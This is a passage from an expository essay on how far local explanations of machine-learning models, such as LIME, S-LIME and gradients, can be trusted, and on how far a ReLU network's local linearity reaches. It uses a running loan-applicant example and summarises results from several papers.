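Narrowing the kernel is the obvious remedy, but it helped less than one might hope. When Laugel and colleagues tuned the kernel width, average local fidelity rose from default LIME's 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset, and from 0.89 to 0.96 on half-moons. Their own method searches outwards from x for the closest point that f puts in the other class, then samples evenly around that point. It scored 0.85 on the credit data and 0.97 on half-moons, and was the best of the three on all five datasets.

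The advantage makes sense for an applicant well inside the declined region, because the samples close to her may all be refusals, which don't show where approvals begin. But the new method explains the nearest stretch of the boundary instead of the behaviour of f around her own record. An explanation of the boundary may well be better for someone who wants the decision reversed.

### A neighbourhood that is too narrow

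LIME also breaks down when its kernel is very narrow. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine measurements, using different kernel widths. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient in the explanation of one wine was zero. Between widths of 0.75 and 100, the order of the features changed.

This again happens because LIME weights its samples only after drawing them. At a kernel width of 0.1, a sample at distance 1 gets a weight of e^(−100), so almost all the weight falls on x itself. A single point does not determine the slope, so the ridge penalty pushes the slope to zero and the surrogate becomes a constant. Drawing more samples does not help when the features are binary, because no sample can lie between x and a copy of x with one feature switched off.

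S-LIME draws its samples at a distance comparable to the chosen width σ and weights them equally. For images and time series, it fades a patch or fragment slightly instead of switching it off. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f, where LIME's collapse to zero. With σ set for each method to give the best average R², the results included:

| Model and data | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
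| Logistic regression, Compas (criminal-justice records) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Network with one hidden layer, Compas | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| ResNet (a deep network), FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| ResNet, StarlightCurves time series | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The best σ for the ResNet on StarlightCurves varied from input to input. In three examples from Gaudel and colleagues, R² peaked at σ = 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For logistic regression on the same data, the same values of σ suited every input. The network's neighbourhood therefore has to be set separately for each input.

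These widths are also very small. For time series, S-LIME multiplies each fragment by a random factor between 1 − σ and 1. At σ = 0.0001, the R² covers changes of at most 0.01 per cent, which would be $5 on an income of $50,000. A surrogate can score very well on such changes and still be useless to an applicant considering a change of realistic size.

Gaudel and colleagues defend the gradient as a target because it has a clear meaning, the rate at which f changes at x. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, object that it can summarise f poorly even near x. They draw a wavy function whose tangents at 0.4 and 0.5 point in very different directions, while a line fitted over the range from 0 to 1 follows the overall trend. Random forests are an extreme case. Their output is constant within small patches, so the gradient is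 zero almost everywhere, and S-LIME correctly returns zeros, which are not useful as an explanation. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based surrogate for such models.

I find the objection persuasive for anyone who wants to act on an explanation. If the applicant can say how large a change she has in mind, that is a better basis for choosing the neighbourhood's size than the R².

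### Surrogates that bend

If f bends within the neighbourhood that matters, one can keep the neighbourhood and fit a curve instead of a straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* does this with splines built from hinge functions, max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), whose slope changes at t. Two hinges at zero reproduce |x₁| exactly. The method also replaces LIME's sampling with N-ball sampling, which picks a random direction from x and then a random distance, with probabilities that follow the kernel, so the samples need no weights afterwards.

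The paper reports an average reduction of 32 per cent in root mean squared error compared with LEMON, an earlier method that combines N-ball sampling with a linear surrogate. The reduction compared with LIME is 65 per cent, but LEMON alone achieves 47 per cent, so much of the gain over LIME comes from better sampling.

The paper's results for neural networks are weaker than the average suggests. At LIME's default kernel width, the network errors on the five datasets average 0.253 for LEMON and 0.241 for the spline, a reduction of about 5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random forests. On the breast cancer data, the spline did worse than LEMON on the network, with an error of 0.287 against 0.228. These errors are large, since they are errors in a probability. On the credit data, narrowing the kernel from the default width to 0.1 reduced the spline's error on the network from 0.308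 to 0.009, a far greater improvement than came from replacing the linear surrogate with a spline.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a different flexible surrogate. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples, replaces the tree's hard thresholds with smooth ones, and adjusts the result by gradient descent. In tests on a network with four hidden layers, this surrogate had a higher R² than a linear one on seven of eight datasets, with the largest gap on California Housing (0.96 against 0.30). The linear surrogate had the higher R² on Ames Housing (0.87 against 0.71). The flexible surrogate's explanations also varied more between runs. On a dataset of handwritten digits, repeated explanations of one input had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear surrogate (1 means that the feature weights always had the same proportions).

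Both sets of scores come from perturbed copies of the input being explained, so neither is evidence about more distant points. A flexible surrogate has no inherent advantage at those points, because it can learn a bend only if some samples lie beyond it. In the small square around (2, 3), x₁ is never negative, so a spline fitted to that square would be straight and would give the same wrong prediction at x₁ = −4 as the tangent.

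The explanation shown to the user may also be simpler than the surrogate that was scored. The spline method combines the contributions of all hinges that involve a feature into a single number. Even if the spline fits perfectly, a single number for x₁ cannot show an applicant that a larger loan helps her below the usual size and hurts her above it. The tree method can show rules instead, which keep more of the surrogate's shape but take longer to read.

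### Training the network to be easier to explain

The remaining repair changes the network f itself. Plumb and colleagues imagine a man whose loan application a network has declined. The network's output has many kinks near his record, so a linear explanation is a poor guide to how he could improve his record. They propose training the network to have fewer kinks. At each training point, their method samples some neighbours, fits a linear function to the network's outputs on them, and adds the fit's mean squared error to the training loss.

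On a medical dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, the penalty reduced the neighbourhood error of LIME's explanations from 0.182 to 0.051 for one of the two output logits. The model's accuracy was 83.0 per cent without the penalty and 83.4 per cent with it. On seven regression datasets, the penalty improved explanation quality by at least about 25 per cent, and its full version had little effect on prediction error or slightly reduced it.

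Plumb and colleagues standardised the inputs and used Gaussian neighbourhoods with σ = 0.5 for the penalty but only 0.1 for the main tests, so most of their scores concern a smaller region than the one they trained on. They offer some evidence of wider reach. On a housing dataset, the error of LIME's explanations rose only slightly as the test neighbourhood widened. The penalty also improved explanations from MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data, and halved their error on the same dataset from 0.066 to 0.033. The benefit therefore extends to neighbourhoods that the penalty did not use. However, neither result shows how one person's explanation performs on distant inputs, and only the people who train the network can apply the penalty.

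Plumb and colleagues also give a bound for inputs outside the training data. If r(f, x) is the squared error of the best linear fit around x, then with probability 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}[r(f,x)]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(f,x_i)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of training points and C limits how much f varies within any neighbourhood. With C = 1, 500 points and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.055, as large as many of the errors in the experiments. The proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires f to be fixed before anyone draws the n points. The penalty trains f on those same points, so the argument strictly works only with a fresh sample. And each new input in this bound gets a new explanation of its own. The bound does not concern the use of one person's explanation for somebody else.

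### What mirrored fidelity guarantees for new applicants

Nagarajan and Li come closer to that question with mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, which tests an explanation made for a nearby point x′ on a real input x. They point out that LIME can query f on any number of artificial samples, so with enough samples its fit will hold on fresh ones from the same neighbourhood. Methods such as MAPLE fit all their explanations to one limited set of real records, so those explanations may suit these records but fail for the next applicant.

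For m such records, Nagarajan and Li proved that with high probability

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g_{x'}(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{new applicants}}\le\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_{x_i}}\bigl[(g_{x'}(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\bigr]}_{\text{applicants on record}}+O\bigl(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}_S\ln m\bigr).$$

The factor R_S, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the simple functions could fit pure noise on m records, and it typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ_S measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It equals 1 if all applicants share one neighbourhood, and the last term then shrinks as the bank collects more records. It equals √m if no two neighbourhoods overlap, in which case the last term never shrinks and the bound is worthless. A very narrow neighbourhood contains so few records that a linear function can fit them by chance.

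For a network this creates a trade-off, because wider neighbourhoods reduce ρ_S but make the linear fit worse. A linear f has no such trade-off, because one neighbourhood can cover the whole population with ρ_S = 1 and no error in the fit.

In experiments with networks on several regression datasets, Nagarajan and Li found neighbourhood widths at which ρ_S grew only like m^0.2, where m is the number of records, and the explanations still fitted well. The last term then shrinks roughly like m^(−0.3), so halving it takes about ten times as many records. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on the records used for fitting rose steadily, but the error on new records fell over part of the range, so explanations fitted to too narrow a neighbourhood did worse on new records.

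The guarantee holds only if new applicants come from the same population as the old ones and f's outputs have a known limit. The bank must also have trained f and chosen the neighbourhoods on separate data; otherwise the bound needs an extra term for the complexity of the network. The guarantee covers the average over applicants, so any one of them may still get a bad explanation. Nagarajan and Li add that for data with very many features, such as images, neighbourhoods of practical size may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

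"New" here means a new person close to the one the explanation was made for. Suppose all the bank's applicants have x₁ between 2 and 6, and neighbourhoods extend 2 units in each direction. Every tangent to x₂ − |x₁| then has a mirrored error of zero for both old and new applicants. The woman at (2, 3) would still be wrong to conclude from her tangent that the bank would approve her at x₁ = −4.

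## The case that local explanations inform only about simple models

The tangent at (2, 3) is wrong at x₁ = −4, and it may not be informative about applicants much closer to (2, 3) either. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that a gradient is not informative even about nearby inputs, unless the reader already knows that the model is simple or someone vouches for the explanation over a whole region. The conjecture behind the paper is that any model with a useful local explanation at every input must already be simple. Nagarajan and Li had suspected a related connection in 2021, between how well local approximations fit a model and how well the model generalises to new data.

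### What an explanation rules out

Proving anything like the conjecture requires a definition of "useful". Günther and colleagues instead require only that an explanation narrow down what f could be, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for usefulness.

Start with the set F of all functions that f might be, given what the reader knows. She may know that f is linear, or only that it is differentiable. She then learns the prediction for x, which leaves the functions

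$$F_{\text{predict}}=\{h\in F: h(x)=f(x)\}.$$

Next she receives the explanation E(f, x). This leaves the functions that also have the same explanation at x:

$$F_{\text{explain}}=\{h\in F_{\text{predict}}: E(h,x)=E(f,x)\}.$$

If the two sets are equal, the explanation is trivial. The simplest case is an explanation that repeats the prediction, such as "We declined your application because our model gave it a score of −1." This is perfectly faithful, since it depends on f and on the applicant and contains nothing false. It also has perfect sufficiency, the measure from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, because everyone with a score of −1 gets the same decision. But every function that gives the applicant this score also gives her this explanation, so she cannot rule out any of them. An explanation that ignores f, such as naming the applicant's largest feature,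 is trivial for the same reason.

But ruling out a few functions is not enough. Suppose f is a decision tree with at most three levels of splits. Like the random forests earlier, it has zero gradient at x unless a split passes exactly through x. Learning that the gradient is zero therefore excludes only the trees with a split through x, and the remaining trees can still behave in almost any way that a tree of this depth can.

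Günther and colleagues therefore compare the complexity of the two sets. They use the Rademacher complexity, the measure of fit to pure noise from the previous section:

$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\right].$$

Each of n randomly drawn inputs z₁ to z_n gets a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. R_n(F) measures how closely the best-matching function in F reproduces these labels, averaged over many draws. A high value means that, for almost any pattern of labels, F contains a function that fits it. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is strictly smaller than R_n(F_predict).

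Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the explained input is 0 with f(0) = 0, and a coin toss sets the label at a single test point z. If the reader knows only that f is linear with a slope between −1 and 1, the function that best matches the label has the steepest slope allowed and scores |z|, which averages 0.5. Once the reader learns the slope from the gradient, f is the only function left. Because f does not depend on the coin toss, its matches and mismatches cancel out on average, and the complexity falls to 0.

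### Linear, nearly linear and merely differentiable functions

Proposition 2 in the paper generalises this example. Suppose the input space is closed and bounded, the data have a positive density on it, and F is the set of linear functions w·x + b with ‖w‖ and |b| below some constant M. The gradient is then informative for every f in F, every x in the interior and every n, because the value and the gradient at x determine f.

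As the network with one bend showed, a reader can work out f from the weights (−1, 1) only if she knows that f is linear. If she already knew both weights as well, the explanation would be trivial. How much a reader learns from the same weights of the same model therefore depends on what she already knows.

Proposition 3 relaxes linearity slightly, so F now contains every differentiable function within ε of some linear function from Proposition 2. However small ε is, the gradient is no longer informative for any f in F.

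Four extra ReLU units are enough to show the problem. Add the following term to the linear model x₂ − x₁, with u = x₁ − 2 and δ = 0.001:

$$p=5\bigl[-\mathrm{ReLU}(u+\delta)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+\tfrac{\delta}{2})-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-\tfrac{\delta}{2})+\mathrm{ReLU}(u-\delta)\bigr].$$

This is a zigzag around x₁ = 2 that never exceeds 0.0025 in height and is zero outside a strip 0.002 wide. If x₁ is in thousands of dollars, it affects only loans within a dollar of the applicant's. Her logit at (2, 3) is still 1, but the gradient there is now (4, 1) instead of (−1, 1), so the explanation wrongly implies that asking for a larger loan would help her. The altered model, once its corners are rounded off to make it differentiable, belongs to the class in Proposition 3 for any ε above 0.0025.

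Proposition 4 drops linearity altogether and lets F contain all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. Again the gradient excludes some functions but is not informative, whatever f, x and n are. The proof uses the same kind of local alteration:

1. Draw the test points z₁ to z_n. With probability 1, none of them coincides with x, so some small ball around x contains none of them.
2. Take any function h in F_predict, whatever its gradient at x.
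3. Replace h with f inside a ball half as wide, leave h unchanged outside the full ball, and join the two smoothly in between.

The new function matches f in value and gradient at x, so it belongs to F_explain. It also matches h at every test point, so it fits the random labels as well as h does. Since this works for every h and every set of labels, the two complexities are equal. The proof also covers Proposition 3. Both functions have the same value at x, so in a small enough ball the alteration can change the slope while barely changing the value, and the result stays within ε of a line.

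The argument also applies to LIME, whose weights depend on f only through its outputs at the inputs LIME queries. A differentiable function can match f at all of those inputs and take any allowed values at other inputs, so LIME's weights are not informative over the class of differentiable functions either.

SHAP is less local, but Günther and colleagues obtain a similar result for it when F contains decision trees of unlimited depth. The version of SHAP they study depends only on the overall average of f and on its values at inputs that share at least one coordinate with x. Random test points almost surely share no coordinate with x, and a deep enough tree can fit each point with a tiny box that leaves the SHAP values unchanged. If the reader knows the tree's maximum depth, SHAP is informative for large enough n.

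Amoukou and Brunel (2025) raise a different objection in *Regional Explanations*. They find that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent.

### Bounded curvature and certified regions

The alteration in the proof needs a function that can turn sharply in a tiny space. Limiting the steepness of f is not enough to prevent this, because a gentle slope can still change direction abruptly. Proposition 6 limits both. It assumes the same kind of input space and data as before, and that f is differentiable with

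$$\|\nabla f(y)\|\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(z)\|\le\beta\,\|y-z\|$$

for all inputs y and z. If the reader knows that f meets these conditions for some finite α and β, the gradient is informative at every interior x and for every n.

The proof pairs each function h that matches f's prediction and gradient at x with its mirror image, 2f(x) − h, which has the same prediction at x but the opposite gradient. If the gradient is not zero, h is above f(x) throughout a small cone of points in the uphill direction, because its slope cannot change abruptly, and the mirror image is below f(x) there. If all the test points fall in this cone and all the labels are −1, the mirror image fits the labels better than h. The explanation rules out the mirror image, so the remaining functions fit these labels less well. A similar argument covers a gradient of zero. The proof only requires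 this combination of points and labels to have a positive probability, however small, so it does not guarantee a large drop in complexity.

The bound β also determines how far the tangent can be trusted. An inequality from the same proof gives

$$\bigl|f(z)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot(z-x)\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|z-x\|^2.$$

The guaranteed distance for an error of at most 0.1 logit units is √(0.2/β), which is about 1.4 if β is 0.1 and about 0.14 if β is 10.

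A ReLU network satisfies no such condition, because its gradient jumps at every bend. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative for functions made of linear pieces if the reader knows in advance where the pieces are. Someone who receives an explanation of a network normally doesn't know this, and the four-unit zigzag example depends on that lack of knowledge.

Proposition 9 adds information to the explanation instead of assuming more about f. The reader knows only that f is differentiable with gradients of at most α. She receives the gradient at x together with a radius r and a number δ, and the provider guarantees that

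$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(z)\|\le\delta\,\|y-z\|$$

for all y and z within r of x. The whole ball must lie inside the input space. This explanation is informative, although the gradient alone is not informative for the same class of functions. Inside the ball, the reader is in the situation of Proposition 6 with β = δ. For the loan network, the natural certificate would be the distance to the nearest bend, which is 2 for the applicant at (2, 3).

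All these results sort explanations into informative and non-informative ones. For the one-feature example it is easy to compute how much the complexity falls, assuming that the gradient at 0 turns out to be zero:

| What the reader knows about f | What she receives | Complexity before | Complexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, slope at most 1 | gradient | 0.500 | 0 |
| Slope at most 1, β = 1 | gradient | 0.500 | 0.167 |
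| Slope at most 1, β = 10 | gradient | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Slope at most 1, β = 100 | gradient | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Slope at most 1 | gradient | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Slope at most 1 | gradient, certified with δ = 1 and r = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
| Slope at most 1 | gradient, certified with δ = 1 and r = 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Within 0.01 of a line with slope at most 1 | gradient | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Differentiable, values from −1 to 1 | gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |

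At β = 100 the gradient meets the definition of informative, but it lowers the complexity by only 1 per cent. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not measure the amount of information, and they leave open which values of β still allow explanations that are useful in practice.

This question gets harder as the number of features grows. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) bounds how long a description must be to approximate, within an error of e, any function whose slope is at most L. The bound grows roughly like (L/e)^d for d features. If L/e = 10, (L/e)^d is 100 for two features and 10²⁰ for twenty. A class of functions with bounded slope can therefore be "simple" enough for a theorem and still contain functions that nobody could describe in full.

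### What the theorems leave open about a trained network

These theorems concern sets of functions and do not imply that a particular network is rough or that its gradient is misleading. The tangent to x₂ − |x₁| at (2, 3) is exact for every positive x₁, even if the applicant cannot know this. Training may also favour networks that are far less rough than the worst functions in the set, and researchers can measure whether it does.

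In the group's follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) respond to this objection. They concede that a bank may be unlikely to use a strangely shaped decision function, but argue that the applicant cannot assume this. They give the example of a random forest that rejects a person, accepts her if she changes one feature, and rejects her again if she changes it further in the same direction.

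This is a good answer for an applicant who has only a letter from the bank, but it is weaker as a claim about developers. The 2025 paper also applies its results to people debugging their own models, and a developer who looks at a single gradient is no better off than the applicant. But she can also query the model around x to find out how quickly the gradient changes there. If it changes slowly, she has grounds for assuming a smaller F, to which Proposition 6 or 9 might apply.

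Another possible reply is that an explanation only has to account for one decision, so it need not reveal anything about the rest of f. Günther and colleagues answer that one cannot formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation, and that the methods themselves probe f at other inputs. The earlier example of the wrongly recorded credit history supports them. Whether correcting the entry would help depends on the output of f at another input, and the gradient can answer that only if it does not change sharply between the two inputs.

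The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an explanation must be informative in this sense to be useful. By the same definition, a list of f's outputs for a million applicants is not informative over the class of all differentiable functions, because such a function can match the whole list and still fit any labels at new inputs. Yet if the applicants were chosen at random, the list would give an excellent estimate of how often the model approves people.

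The paper's result on anchors shows the difficulty more clearly. An anchor explains a decision with a rule, like the earlier one about income and debt ratio, and reports the rule's precision, which is 1 minus the relevance error. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is not informative if f may be a tree of any depth. But if the precision is 99 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that the rule correctly predicts the decision for a randomly chosen applicant who meets it, however deep the tree. Rademacher complexity does not capture this because the function is chosen after the test points are drawn, whereas a bank trains its model before the next applicant arrives. Choosing the function afterwards allows the rare exceptions to fall on exactly the test points.

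This objection may hold for a surrogate that someone has checked on fresh random points from a stated region, but not for the bare gradient, which comes with no such percentage.

The size of the neighbourhood also matters more than Proposition 3 might suggest. In the one-feature example with wiggles of up to 0.01, the reader could be given the slope of a least-squares line fitted over the whole range instead of the gradient at 0. The wiggles can shift this slope by at most 0.015, so the complexity falls from 0.52 to below 0.03. Günther and colleagues expect their negative results to carry over to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods, but accept that methods covering larger parts of the input space may behave differently. A wide fit is informative for functions that are nearly linear overall, even when the gradient is not. For a function with a large bend, such as x₂ − |x₁|, a wide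 fit again gives a line that matches neither arm of the boundary.

The paper proves only what its authors call a first version of the conjecture. They deliberately do not define the complexity of a single function, so no theorem shows that f must be simple if its explanations are useful at every input. Some of their results also apply to very complex functions. For example, an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 that covers a positive share of the population is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the decision throughout a region.

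The explanation cards in the 2026 paper apply this idea of a guaranteed region. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to an applicant without savings. The card suggests saving 100 DM. It states that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision. Without the card, she might well open a checking account to look more creditworthy.

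A card can also show that the region is too small to be useful, which the word "informative" would hide. But the applicant has to trust the bank's account of the region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves lower bounds on the number of model queries an outsider needs to check explanations.

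## How far a network's local linearity reaches

Researchers can compute from a ReLU network's weights exactly where the linear function at x stops applying, so they can test whether trained networks are better behaved than the worst functions in Günther and colleagues' theorems. Measuring the linear function's error beyond that boundary takes more work, and the error depends heavily on how the network was trained.

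### Reading the linear function from the weights

Take a network with three hidden units that scores loan applicants on their income x₁ and debt x₂, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1),\quad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B),\quad f=C-0.5.$$

The bank approves anyone whose logit f is positive. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars and a debt of 20,000 is at (4, 2). All three units are on there, which means that each ReLU receives a positive number and passes it through unchanged. Dropping the ReLUs from the formula gives

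$$f=(x_1-x_2)-(x_2-1)-0.5=x_1-2x_2+0.5.$$

The list of which units are on and which are off is called the activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern share one linear function, and the pattern of this applicant holds as long as

$$x_1-x_2\ge 0,\qquad x_2-1\ge 0,\qquad x_1-2x_2+1\ge 0.$$

These inequalities describe a polytope, a region with flat faces. The weights (1, −2) describe the network exactly inside this region but imply nothing about its output elsewhere. For example, if the applicant paid off her whole debt, the weights would predict a logit of 4.5, but the network would give 3.5, because Unit B switches off when her debt falls below 10,000 dollars and each remaining dollar of debt then counts only half as much.

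Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the calculation for any number of layers. Let Σ⁽ᵏ⁾ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on at x and a 0 for each unit that is off. If layer k has weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and constants b⁽ᵏ⁾, its units receive V⁽ᵏ⁾x + c⁽ᵏ⁾, where V⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾, c⁽¹⁾ = b⁽¹⁾ and

$$V^{(k+1)}=W^{(k+1)}\Sigma^{(k)}V^{(k)},\qquad c^{(k+1)}=W^{(k+1)}\Sigma^{(k)}c^{(k)}+b^{(k+1)}.$$

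The V and c of the output layer are the weights and the constant of the local linear function. Each hidden unit j adds one inequality to the definition of the polytope, V_j x + c_j ≥ 0 if the unit is on and ≤ 0 if it is off. Each polytope of a network with 1,000 hidden units therefore has at most 1,000 faces. The calculation takes little more computation than the prediction, but it requires the network's weights, which an applicant doesn't have.

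Faces from later layers can change direction only where they meet faces from earlier layers. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that separates a circle from the ring around it. In the loan network, unit C switches at x₁ = 2x₂ − 1 when the debt is above 10,000 dollars and at x₁ = x₂ when it is below. The decision boundary also bends at 10,000 dollars of debt.

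### The distance to the nearest face

A unit's face is the flat surface where its input is zero. The distance from x to that surface is the size of the unit's input divided by the length of its gradient, so the distance to the nearest face is

$$d_B(x)=\min_j\frac{|V_jx+c_j|}{\lVert V_j\rVert}.$$

For the applicant at (4, 2):

| Unit | Input as a function of her record | Value | Distance to the face |
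|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1.41 |
| B | x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The explanation is therefore exact for every record within 0.45 of hers, or about 4,500 dollars. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived the same formula at about the same time. The distance can be zero. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, warn that a network can be linear at a point but not around it, which happens when the point lies on a face.

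The radius is the distance to the nearest face, so the explanation can stay exact farther out in other directions. Lee and colleagues point out that a polytope is convex, so if two inputs have the same activation pattern, the network is linear on the whole line between them. To confirm that an explanation is exact for a planned change, the bank only has to check that the pattern at the end of the change is the same as at the start. Paying off 10,000 dollars takes the applicant to (4, 1), more than twice the radius away, and the weights are exact all the way. The explanation can also stay exact beyond a face, if the neighbouring polytope has the same slope.

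Croce and colleagues use the radius to check the decision boundary. The applicant's local function reaches zero at a distance of 0.5/√5 = 0.22, at an income of 39,000 dollars and a debt of 22,000 dollars. This point is closer than any face, so it must be the nearest point where the network itself changes its decision. Someone at (6, 2) gets the same weights, but her local boundary is 1.12 away, farther than her nearest face at 1.00. The boundary is in the right place for her too, but proving it requires checking what the network does beyond that face.

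### Region sizes in trained networks

Lee and colleagues measured these distances in a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 98 per cent accuracy. The median distance from a test image to the nearest face was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 images was 0.0091. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades of grey are 0.0039 apart, so the median distance is less than a sixth of a one-shade change in a single pixel.

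Most directions allow larger changes. When Lee and colleagues instead added up the changes over all pixels, the median image could change by a total of 0.0053, in any combination, without leaving its region. That is enough to change any one pixel by one shade, but not by two. The 10,000 test images had 10,000 different gradients, so no two shared a local explanation. A linear classifier would have the same weights for all of them.

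With ordinary training, it is also rare for the region to contain the nearest decision boundary. Croce and colleagues counted the test images for which their distance check proves that it does, and then repeated the count after penalising training images that lie close to a face or a decision boundary:

| Images and network | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
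| Clothing, one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Clothing, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The low percentages mean that the local linear function alone is almost never enough to guarantee where an ordinarily trained network's nearest boundary is, whereas for a linear classifier it always is. The local boundaries may still be correct, since the check can fail for a correct one, as it did for the applicant at (6, 2).

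A network can keep the same label across a very large number of small linear regions, even though the exact weights behind the label change from one region to the next. For an ordinary one-hidden-layer network on the digits, Croce and colleagues used an earlier certification method to prove that at least a third of the test images keep their correct label under any change of size up to 0.3. That is more than 30 times the largest radius Lee and colleagues found for a linear region, although they studied a different network.

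*Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) also bounds how many linear regions lie near an input. It calculates, layer by layer, how much each unit's input could change within a given radius. A unit cannot switch if that amount is too small to bring its input to zero. If C units might switch, there are at most 2^C linear regions within that radius. Within 0.5 of the applicant at (4, 2), only the third unit might switch, so there are at most two regions, and the actual number is two. With 30 units that might switch, the bound exceeds a billion and is little help in estimating the true number.

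Zhu and colleagues applied this to small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in 6 × 6 pixel images, using a radius of 0.4. The average bound fell during the first rounds of training and then rose again. It tended to be higher around training images than around random ones. If the true counts follow the same pattern, testing an explanation on random images could make the network look more linear than it is around real images.

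### Training for larger regions

The penalty of Lee and colleagues acts on the two quantities in the distance formula. It discourages steep gradients in the hidden units and keeps their inputs away from zero:

$$\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert^2+C\max(0,\,1-|z_j|),$$

where z_j is the input to unit j and C is now a constant that weighs the two parts. On the digits, this raised the median radius from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98 per cent, and to 0.0297 at 97 per cent. The last figure is about 50 times the original, but it is still less than eight shades of grey in one pixel. In that network some 1s and 7s also fell in the same region, so a single linear function told them apart.

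The evidence is weaker for larger networks. Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on photographs with about 270,000 input values each, which made computing the exact radius impractical, so they measured how much the gradient changes at random points in a small box around each photograph. The penalty reduced the median change by about 6 per cent, from 777 to 732, with accuracy almost unchanged. This measure cannot be compared directly with the radius, since a network can have larger regions and still change its slope a lot between them, but a 6 per cent reduction would do little to extend how far an explanation holds.

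The traffic-sign results in the table above show the same limit. For the network with one hidden layer, the penalty raised the share of certified boundaries from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, while the test error fell from 12.3 to 11.2 per cent. For the convolutional network, which made fewer errors to begin with, the share stayed at zero.

### Linear again, far from the data

A ReLU network also becomes exactly linear again far enough along a straight line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for every ray from the origin, that is, when all of an input's features are multiplied by the same growing factor. The network has finitely many linear regions and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it and must eventually enter one it never leaves.

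The linear function in that last region may differ from the one at x. If the income and debt of the applicant at (4, 2) grow in proportion, she never leaves her polytope and her logit stays at 0.5. If her debt starts at 22,000 dollars instead of 20,000, her logit starts at 0.1 and falls as both amounts grow in proportion. Her local weights give the correct logit until the amounts reach 2.5 times their original size, where unit C switches off. Beyond that point the logit stays at −0.5, whereas her local weights would give −3.5 at ten times the original amounts.

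A network can be linear far from its training data and still be untrustworthy there. Hein and colleagues show that the network's confidence in one class approaches 100 per cent along almost every ray, provided no two classes have identical weights in the final linear region. A linear surrogate fitted at that distance could have a perfect R² but describe only inputs that nobody will submit. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and the ray eventually leaves it.

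### When crossing a face changes little

An explanation does not have to be exact to be useful, so the radius of the linear region is a strict standard. When a single unit switches, the error grows from zero at the region's boundary, at a rate that depends on how strongly the unit affects the output. Unit B in the loan network has a weight of −1, and paying off the last 10,000 dollars of debt produces an error of 1 in the logit. If the weight were −0.01, the error would be 0.01, too small for the applicant to notice.

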